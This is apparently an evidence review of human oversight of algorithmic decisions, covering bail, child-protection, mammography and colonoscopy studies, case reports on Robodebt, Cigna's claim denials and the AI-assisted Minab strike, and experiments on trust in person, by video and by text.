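A randomised trial of another pretrial tool had a different result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which sets out a method for judging such trials, found that showing the tool's recommendations to a judge did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made them worse. The two findings are compatible if judges differ as much as Angelova and colleagues say, because a trial with very few judges might happen to include a good one.

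Dyevre (2026), reviewing the research in *Man and Machine*, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges can also use a risk score to justify what they already wanted to do. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges facing heavy caseloads and public scrutiny cited scores selectively to support harsher conditions. In Kentucky, Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, as judges varied in how closely they followed them.

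A benefits agency could find out which officers make useful overrides by assigning them claims at random and following up a sample of refusals. Without random assignment, an officer who handles the hardest claims could look like the worst reviewer.

### Child protection teams and their scores

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handled wrong scores better than most of those judges did. In 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores reports of suspected abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, to help workers decide which families to investigate. A technical fault, discovered only later, made some of the scores they saw too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

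Workers partly corrected for the errors. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated reports with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports, so the workers seem to have picked the right ones.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Above a certain score, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool marked in this way by mistake, compared with 66% of all the reports it marked, so they could recognize the mistakes to some extent. The call itself may have justified investigating some of the mistaken cases.

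Nothing suggests that the workers knew the tool was faulty. They had heard the allegation and could read the family's original records, which contained the correct information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers had time to read the records and had learned the job before the tool existed. The study could not test these explanations, and most of the errors in the scores were small. A worker who has never decided without a score might do worse, much as Bainbridge feared for the next generation of plant operators.

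*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports until they all agreed on what to do. For randomly chosen households, the team could consult a score for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The score used the family's history with the agency but not the new allegation, which only the team had. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, and used hospital records to measure harm independently of the agency's decisions.

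Children in the households with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which narrowly meets that standard (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six components in advance, but not the method of combining them. Most other methods gave similar results, although counting the relevant visits gave a weaker one (p = 0.100). The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

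The teams investigated about the same share of families as before, roughly 30%, and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores, so they did not get this result by following the score. Their choices still improved. Children they decided not to investigate had fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool.

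The teams' notes suggest why. When a score was available, the teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could give more attention to what the caller had just reported. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those in which the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

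This trial tested whether scores help teams, not whether teams with scores do better than the algorithm alone. Legal constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated it. They assumed that the agency would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, and that children who would no longer be investigated would be no worse off. Although this second assumption favored the algorithm, the algorithm alone did no better than the teams with scores under realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps. The teams' results looked slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error, so the paper's claim that people and algorithm together would outperform automation is too confident.

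In the simulation, following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without it. These gaps were smaller when workers used the score. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly significant reduction in health gaps between groups, but a software problem caused that result, and the reduction is not significant in the February 2026 version. Rittenhouse (2026) found that the older tool in Allegheny County reduced the gaps between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home.

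In the Colorado meetings, officials deliberated without the families. Families whom the team decided not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. The trial therefore supports discussing a score with colleagues, but it does not show what a team would gain by hearing from the family first.

### Radiologists in the MASAI trial

The MASAI trial tested human-in-the-loop design on a much larger scale, in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. An AI system scored each mammogram for risk and assigned those with higher scores to two radiologists and the rest to one. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

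The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual one between April 2021 and December 2022. Researchers then followed the women to see who developed cancer after a clear result, known as interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports these cases, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings together the results of the trial's three main analyses.

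| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the results rule out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set. The researchers also counted fewer large and aggressive interval cancers with AI.

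Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so both should have had about the same amount of cancer. Some of the extra tumours would probably have appeared after the follow-up ended, and some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

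MASAI is strong evidence that an organisation can cut human checking substantially without making detection worse, if it focuses the remaining checks on the cases most likely to need them. The trial provides less evidence about how well radiologists catch the AI's errors, because no group had AI without a radiologist. It also tested the risk scores and the image marks together, so their separate effects are unknown. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce AI-supported screening, and the trial's result gives them better grounds than most organisations have for changing how people check a machine.

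### Whether doctors lose their skill

A system can improve results while people use it but leave them less able to work without it. A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland attracted attention because it seemed to show this effect. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen as they work.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a comparison of 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months afterwards. None of these colonoscopies used AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

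However, the patients in the two periods differed. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate, but other differences may have lowered it. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, and that it is unclear how some patients came to have a colonoscopy without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed. Three months is also too short to tell whether skills might recover.

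Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

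| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was still higher than before AI, but mainly because the doctors who had always found the most polyps did more of the later procedures. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were about the same as before AI, so there was no clear sign of either lost skill or lasting learning. Experienced doctors' polyp detection did not change significantly at any stage. Their results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. A loss as large as in the Polish study, which estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, therefore looks unlikely in Norway.

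The two studies measured slightly different things. In an Italian trial that Sánchez describes, much of the benefit of AI came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, most of which the Norwegian measure leaves out. Doctors could therefore have become worse at finding the smallest growths without that measure detecting it. Some inexperienced doctors also did very few procedures after the AI was removed. Still, the Norwegian study deserves more weight because it followed the same doctors for longer and its comparison was planned in advance. Loss of skill remains a reasonable worry, but nobody has yet shown that working with AI generally causes it.

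Whether doctors become worse when AI is off matters more where AI helps only modestly. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* examined routine records of 17,604 colonoscopies and found adenoma detection rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without, with no gain for advanced adenomas. A clinic could lose a gain of about two percentage points if its doctors became much worse whenever the system was off.

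### What seems to make human input useful

The best-supported feature is access to information that the machine lacks. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, the Allegheny workers had the correct records, and the best bail judges seem to have used what they learned about defendants' health and finances. But the other judges had access to similar information and still made worse decisions than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues mention that judges can see a defendant's appearance, which may not predict misconduct. Meeting someone in person provides both useful and irrelevant information. In an interview, the benefits officer might learn about the sister's loan to the claimant, or she might form a bad impression of a claimant who is honest but nervous.

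These studies show that people can add something a score leaves out. They suggest that this is because people had information the score didn't include, but they don't prove it, because none of them randomly gave some reviewers more information than others.

The evidence for asking people to make fewer but weightier decisions is mixed. Claude Code's users object to plans much more often than to single actions, but nobody knows how many of those objections prevent harm. Bail decisions are also weighty, and most judges made them worse. MASAI is stronger evidence for reducing the number of checks, because it was a randomised trial of the whole arrangement and followed the results for two years. However, the radiologists also had the AI's marks, so the trial does not show that reading fewer mammograms made anyone more attentive.

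People reviewing AI recommendations plausibly need enough time, but there is little direct evidence for this. In Colorado, the benefits were concentrated in reports that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. However, teams presumably talked longer about difficult cases, and giving them the score did not make discussions longer. De-Arteaga and colleagues also credit the time that hotline workers had to read the records, but could not test its effect. It is unclear whether doubling the time for each claim would improve an agency's decisions or only delay them.

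The evidence on feedback is even weaker. A bail judge may hear about a defendant who commits a violent crime after release, but she can never learn whether someone she detained would have behaved well. The weaker judges' reaction to violent cases suggests that this one-sided feedback can make decisions worse. Routine use can also fail to expose a bad system. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that was already in clinical use, and only an outside evaluation showed that it distinguished poorly between patients who would develop sepsis and those who would not.

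A benefits agency could give its officers more balanced feedback by re-examining a random sample of both approvals and refusals and telling the officers what it found. It would need to test this too, because the experiments on visual search suggest that constant feedback can make people less willing to object when errors are rare.

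## Case reports of checks that failed and checks that held

An inquiry into a single failure can often show what a reviewer saw before approving a mistake, because investigators read the emails and question the people involved. Court files and hospital records cover thousands of decisions but rarely include this detail. One well-documented case is also enough to refute the claim that a human approval step always prevents a certain kind of error.

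A single case can't show how often a check fails. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, and one of them was a school. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the others were mistakes, or how many wrong targets reviewers had already removed, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the mistakes reviewers caught. Hindsight also makes an ignored warning look more obvious than it was, because the same office may have received hundreds of similar warnings that came to nothing.

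### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme closely resembles the example of the benefits officer, except that it removed the officer. The Department of Human Services used it from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits, who had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the department divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported. If the two figures didn't match, the system automatically raised a debt.

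A student might earn nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits and report this truthfully, then leave benefits and earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the rest of the year. The formula averages her yearly income of 26,000 dollars to 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars while on benefits. An expert who examined the method for the official inquiry explains in The Conversation that it suited people with stable earnings, but not students or others without standard full-time work.

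The automation was therefore little more than a division and a comparison. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the inquiry described fixed business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun says Robodebt was not technically AI, but that the inquiry's basic message was that it needed a human in the loop.

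For years, when tax records didn't match reported incomes, the department had a compliance officer look at the file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. Recipients now had to spot errors themselves, sometimes for income from as far back as 2010.

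Ministers and senior officials had about three years in which they could have stopped the whole scheme. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, says that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging during that time. Each decision was a human check that worked for one person, but the department kept using the method.

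The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that income averaging gave inaccurate results and broke the law on how to calculate income. Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at 1.73 billion Australian dollars, against more than 400,000 people. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reports that the Commission had evidence from 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 government documents, so its account is much better supported than most reports of AI failures.

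Putting an officer back into the process would have helped only if the officer could find out what the person had earned in each fortnight. An officer who just compared the averaged figure with the reported one would have found the same false discrepancy that the computer produced, and approved the debt.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna kept doctors in its review process but let them reject claims without opening the patients' files. Insurance rules in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy, as Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in a 2023 ProPublica investigation. Cigna's system, called PxDx, compared the procedure on each bill with the patient's diagnosis and flagged claims that didn't match the company's list.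 Doctors could then reject the flagged claims in batches.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total, according to company documents that ProPublica obtained. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica (also quoted in Becker's, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*). The doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

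The doctors were in the loop in the strictest sense, because the company needed their sign-off. They could have stopped a wrongful denial, but they saw only that the software had selected the claim, and 1.2 seconds is too short to learn anything else. Their approval was clearly nominal and would probably fail the test that the Amsterdam court applied to Uber's reviewers.

Cigna replied that the article had created "many mischaracterizations and misleading perceptions" and said it would explain the process to regulators. It objected that PxDx denied payment, not care, that the company did not reward doctors for denying care, and that the story gave the impression that PxDx had saved billions of dollars. ProPublica answered that it had not claimed that PxDx denied care or that Cigna rewarded doctors for doing so. In these objections, Cigna did not dispute the 1.2 seconds or the unopened files.

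The documents show that doctors weren't checking, but not how many denials were wrong. If the list of matching diagnoses was accurate, most of the denials may have followed the policy. Appeals would be a poor guide to the number of wrong denials. According to a PBS report by Ali Rogin, American insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of them. A doctor who wrongly rejected a claim would therefore seldom hear about it.

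### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182, including at least 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings as of 26 November. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists.

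The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American databases still listed the school as a military site. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into how this happened. New walls had apparently separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

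Before the strike, the military entered the site and other candidate targets into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that uses AI to combine intelligence and speed up targeting. Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated records. It is unclear why they thought it would. Work on target lists that used to take hours now took minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

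CNN's sources put more of the blame on senior commanders. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that the databases contained warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, and that commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. Both accounts may be true, since they describe different people, but they call for different remedies. Software that flags old records would help staff who believe the records are current, but it would do much less for commanders who have already seen a warning and decided to go ahead.

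Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. Palantir has since added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes may well help, but staff had relied on a check that did not exist, and they could come to rely on the new one just as uncritically.

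It is unknown how much AI affected the decision. The military had listed the site for years, and a letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) says the school was on preselected lists of "verified targets". A slower process using the same database might have chosen it too. The published accounts also don't establish why Maven recommended it, who gave the final approval, or how long that person spent on it. The review time can't be calculated from the rate of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, because many people could work on the list at once and start before the war. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have checked very little.

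Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of error. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters most. Analysts normally review the intelligence in full after a notable strike, but CNN's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered such a review for Minab. A US official replied that a separate, independent investigation had taken its place.

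### Two errors that people stopped

In a second case from the same war, the military called off the boarding of a Chinese cargo ship after catching an AI error. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship, and it wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to format the claim as a normal-looking intelligence report, which commanders believed. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the claim had come from a chatbot. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts the case from a CNN report.

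CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The published accounts don't explain what made the officials look again. They had one ship to consider instead of a thousand targets, and a mistake could have started a conflict with China, so they had the opportunity and a strong reason to check. But the analyst and the commanders had already let the error through, and CNN's sources said similar mistakes had happened before.

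The most famous example of a person stopping a machine's error is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983. A satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Ground radar later showed no missiles, and investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warnings. The system was automated but did not use AI. Petrov also had no power to launch anything himself, so his superiors might still have stopped the error if he had passed the warning on as real.

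Petrov had only minutes, while the officials responsible for Robodebt had years, so time alone cannot explain why his check held and theirs failed. Petrov had knowledge from outside the system. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he didn't fully trust the satellite system, which he knew was new. Cigna's doctors had no comparable information in front of them when they clicked, and would have had to open the patient's file to get it.

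The people in charge of Robodebt and the Minab strike did have outside information, if the reports about Minab are right. Tribunals had rejected income averaging, and databases contained warnings that the targeting intelligence was old. But Robodebt was meant to recover money for the budget, and the commanders wanted targets quickly, so taking the warnings seriously would have hindered both aims. Petrov, by contrast, had good reason to hope that the alarm was false. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, the Cigna doctors mainly lacked knowledge of the case, while the officials and commanders seem to have lacked fitting intentions.

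Petrov's success is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because an officer who dismissed every alarm, real or false, would have made the same correct decision that night. Petrov gave sensible reasons, but he later put the odds that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty. His case is good evidence that a person with a few minutes and some independent knowledge can stop a machine's error, but we can't tell from it how many other officers would have done the same.

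### Who takes the blame

Elish's "moral crumple zone" takes its name from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator blamed for a failure she could not control similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built or bought it. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Many accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, although confusing instruments or automation had also contributed.

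Petrov's treatment fits the idea well, even though he prevented the accident. Petrov said his superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm. He believed that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty satellites.

Robodebt doesn't fit the pattern of blaming the human operator, because the scheme had no operator to blame for each debt. At first the burden fell on the recipients, who had to prove that they owed nothing. The Royal Commission later criticised ministers and senior officials, who had far more control over the scheme than any clerk. It could do this because it had the power to demand documents and question witnesses. A less thorough inquiry into a system with a human approver might have blamed only the approver.

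Cigna's doctors fit this description only partly. Their names were on the denials, while the company had designed the process and, according to ProPublica, tracked how fast they worked. But a doctor who signs a medical decision without reading the file bears some responsibility, because she knows she hasn't done the review her signature implies. ProPublica mostly blamed the company, so the doctors did not shield it from criticism. They may still have protected it legally by letting it say that a doctor had reviewed each denial.

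People near a machine can also deserve blame. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor writes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Whether the crew were a moral crumple zone depends on how far the ship's equipment and procedures misled them, not only on who was blamed.

It is too early to apply the idea to Minab, because without the Pentagon's report outsiders can't tell which of its staff had a realistic chance to stop the strike. An inquiry could blame the staff who trusted Maven, even if their superiors had given them a thousand targets and too little time. Commanders who, according to CNN's sources, bypassed warnings from their own databases could instead blame the machine by citing "overreliance on AI". A United Nations fact-finding mission held the United States as a whole responsible, finding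 reasonable grounds to believe that it had committed a war crime by failing to do everything feasible to verify the target. Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility.

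## Laboratory experiments on trust in person, by video and by text

When a benefits officer decides a claim from her screen, she and the claimant have no chance to build trust. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied how talking affects trust, mostly by giving strangers real money and a reason to cheat each other. Older experiments found a large advantage for meeting in person. Newer ones, which include video calls and online chat, have not consistently found this advantage.

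### Two games with real money

In a social dilemma, each person gains by being selfish, but everyone is better off if they all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, used these payoffs:

| | The other person cooperates | The other person defects |
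|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 8, they get 8 | You get 0, they get 12 |
| You defect | You get 12, they get 0 | You get 4, they get 4 |

You earn 4 more by defecting, whatever the other person does, but if you both defect, you each earn half as much as if you had both cooperated. Many people will cooperate if they expect the other person to do the same, so their choice partly shows how much they trust that person. But a very generous person might cooperate even while expecting the other person to defect.

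In the trust game, a sender and a receiver each start with $10. The sender passes on as much of her money as she likes, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to send back. If the sender passes on all $10, the receiver has $40. He can return $20, which leaves them with $20 each, or keep everything and leave her with nothing. The game measures trust by the amount she sends and, separately, trustworthiness by the share he returns.

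Researchers measure behaviour because people risk nothing when they answer a survey. Someone can say that most people can be trusted and then refuse to risk a dollar on a stranger. But both games measure only trust between people, not trust in a procedure or an institution.

### What the older experiments found

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 results and found that people cooperated more when they could communicate, by about one standard deviation overall (d = 1.01). The effect size was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages.

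If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average person who had talked face-to-face would be more cooperative than about 89% of people who had not communicated, compared with about 68% for the average person who had exchanged written messages. Communication increased cooperation more in larger groups. Whether people communicated before the game or between rounds made no clear difference.

The gap between 1.21 and 0.46 probably overstates what writing loses today. The two figures come from sets of experiments that may have differed in other ways, and many of the experiments used media that people now rarely use or had not yet learned to use. *Facebook-to-Facebook* (Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk, 2015) describes a 1996 experiment in which most participants spent their time online writing over each other instead of reading messages and replying. People who have used group chats for years would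 probably manage better.

Spencer and Russell (2025), in *When words fail*, report a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which people cooperated more without communication.

### Why talking helps

He and colleagues tested three explanations. Meeting someone may reduce social distance, making it harder to cheat them. It may help people tell who is likely to cooperate, so they can cooperate in return. It also lets people make promises, which many dislike breaking.

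The experiment, at the University of Amsterdam, had four conditions. In the first, participants chose whether to cooperate, then met their partner for ten seconds in silence. In the second, the silent meeting came before the choice. In the third, they talked for two minutes before choosing but could not say anything that might turn out to be a lie about their choice, which ruled out promises. In the fourth, they talked for the same time without restrictions. After choosing and meeting, all participants estimated the chance that their partner had cooperated.

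| Arrangement | Share who cooperated | Average estimate of the partner's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Choose, then meet in silence | 21% | 34% |
| Meet in silence, then choose | 24% | 37% |
| Talk without promises, then choose | 43% | 55% |
| Talk freely, then choose | 77% | 70% |

Seeing the partner first made almost no difference, so He and colleagues found no evidence that social distance mattered. Some of the silent pairs signaled with their hands by making an X, the label for cooperating. The researchers excluded pairs who broke the rules, which lowered the silent group's measured cooperation rate from 33% to 24%.

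Talking without promises raised cooperation by 19 percentage points, and allowing promises raised it by another 34. Although allowing promises added more, He and colleagues attribute most of the total increase to detection. They reason that a promise may bind the person who makes it and also gives the listener a reason to expect cooperation.

To separate these effects, they used the first three arrangements to estimate how often people cooperate at each level of confidence in their partner. People who talked freely were more confident, and on that basis 62.4% of them should have cooperated. In fact 77% did. He and colleagues attribute the extra 14.6 points to the binding force of promises. Out of the total increase of 56 points, this gives:

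- binding promises: 14.6 / 56, or about 26%
- detection: 41.4 / 56, or about 74%

Those percentages come from the 2015 working paper. The published version of *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (2017) also ranks detection first and promises second, and finds no role for social distance. *Social gaze dynamics in teams* (Nieken and Reuscher, 2026) cites the share due to detection as 73.3%.

"Detection" here covers every increase in people's confidence, including confidence they gained from hearing a promise and optimism that turned out to be wrong, so the result does not measure the value of eye contact alone. Without promises, people's estimates averaged only 16 points higher for partners who cooperated than for partners who defected, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.066). When they could talk freely, the difference was 37 points. Much of what people detected therefore seems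 to have come from what their partners said.

Promises predicted cooperation well. Of the 61 people who made at least a weak promise, 54 cooperated, compared with 3 of the 13 who made none. This may be partly because cooperative people are more willing to make promises. In an experiment that He and colleagues mention, people tended to keep written promises even when they knew their partner had never received them.

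People can make promises by text, so these results are a weaker reason to meet in person than the 74% figure alone would be. The experiment also compared talking in person with not talking at all, so it can't show how much of the benefit a video call or a text chat would have kept.

### Facebook and chat in Hawaii

Abatayo and colleagues compared communication media directly, using 220 students at an American university. In one game, 124 of them played in groups of four. Each player had 10 tokens per round and could keep them or put them in a shared fund. A token was worth 1 to a player who kept it, and a token in the fund paid 0.5 to every member of the group. Each player earned 10 if everyone kept all their tokens and 20 if everyone contributed them all. A player who contributed nothing while the others contributed everything earned 25.

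After ten rounds, the researchers formed new groups and let most of them communicate for ten minutes. Some groups talked around a table, some posted in a Facebook group where they could see each other's names and profiles, and some used an anonymous text chat. The groups then played ten more rounds. The other 96 students played the trust game once before communicating and once afterwards, with a partner from their discussion group.

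| | Tokens given, before | Tokens given, after | Dollars sent, before | Dollars sent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 3.85 | 9.89 | 5.83 | 9.17 |
| Facebook | 3.49 | 9.14 | 4.17 | 8.42 |
| Anonymous chat | 4.97 | 9.22 | 6.67 | 9.83 |
| No communication | 3.69 | 3.63 | 6.58 | 6.17 |

All three media produced large increases, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. In the trust game, the Facebook groups exchanged about 35 messages each, compared with 121 statements in the groups that met in person, but more of the Facebook messages were about the game.

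The researchers concluded that young American adults were now "just as adept" at communicating online as in person. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because groups that met in person gave 9.89 out of a possible 10 tokens, which left almost no room for a larger advantage from meeting. The samples were also small, with seven to ten groups per medium in this game and 12 pairs per medium in the trust game. Nobody over student age took part, so the experiment doesn't show that growing up online explains the result.

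The results show that groups can make a simple plan and stick to it by text. Almost every group that could communicate agreed that everyone would contribute all 10 tokens, and all but one of the groups that agreed kept to the plan until the last round or two. The plan was easy to find and fair to everyone, but disputes over benefit claims seldom have a solution like that.

In the trust game, senders risked more, but the share receivers returned did not change significantly in any medium. In *Communication, Expectations and Trust* (2020), the same researchers attribute the senders' greater trust partly to higher expectations of a fair return. Senders were much more likely to pass on everything, and to expect a fair share back, if the group had explicitly discussed doing so.

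### Video calls

Video should lose less than text because it carries faces and voices, but it usually prevents people from seeing exactly where others are looking. Nieken and Reuscher suspected this might harm cooperation. They put eye-tracking glasses on 68 teams of three strangers and had each team build a puzzle together for five minutes, either in one room or by video. Each member then privately decided how many pieces, from 0 to 12, to contribute to a paid team task. Contributing 3 was best for a selfish player, but the team earned the most if everyone contributed 9.

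Team members looked at each other simultaneously for 11.3% of the time in person and 4.8% on video. The in-person teams contributed 18.65 pieces compared with 17.03 for the video teams, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.338). The in-person teams also felt no closer as a team than the video teams did.

Nieken and Reuscher also tested whether the extra eye contact caused more cooperation, and found no significant effect. A different analysis showed a positive relationship among the teams that met in person, but the relationship did not appear consistently when they analysed the two settings separately with more controls. They still present this as initial evidence that returning someone's gaze increases cooperation, and warn about moving meetings online. That warning is premature, but the experiment doesn't show that the two settings are equivalent either. By a rough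 calculation from its figures, meeting in person could have raised contributions by as much as 5 pieces per team, or lowered them by nearly 2.

The strongest case against video comes from experiments on judging strangers. In *Media Naturalness and the Ability to Predict Generosity*, White, Neufeld and Roghanizad (2016) had pairs of students chat for five minutes, 98 of them in person and 107 on large high-definition screens. The students did not yet know the details of the game that would follow. Each then gave the other $0, $2, $4 or $6, which the researchers doubled, and predicted what the other would give. A correct prediction earned $8.

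Students who met in person predicted exactly right 66% of the time, compared with 33% for those who met on video. Guesses unrelated to the partner would also have been right about a third of the time. The video group would have been right 42% of the time if they had predicted $6 for everyone. Instead, they tended to predict that their partners would give what they themselves had given. The students who met in person did not show this tendency.

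Yet the average gift was nearly identical, $4.49 in person and $4.47 on video, and so was the average prediction. People were about as generous and trusting overall on video, but it seems to have made them worse at telling whom to trust. A benefits officer who interviews claimants by video could likewise become worse at telling which of them are honest, and not notice because she would be just as willing to believe them as in person.

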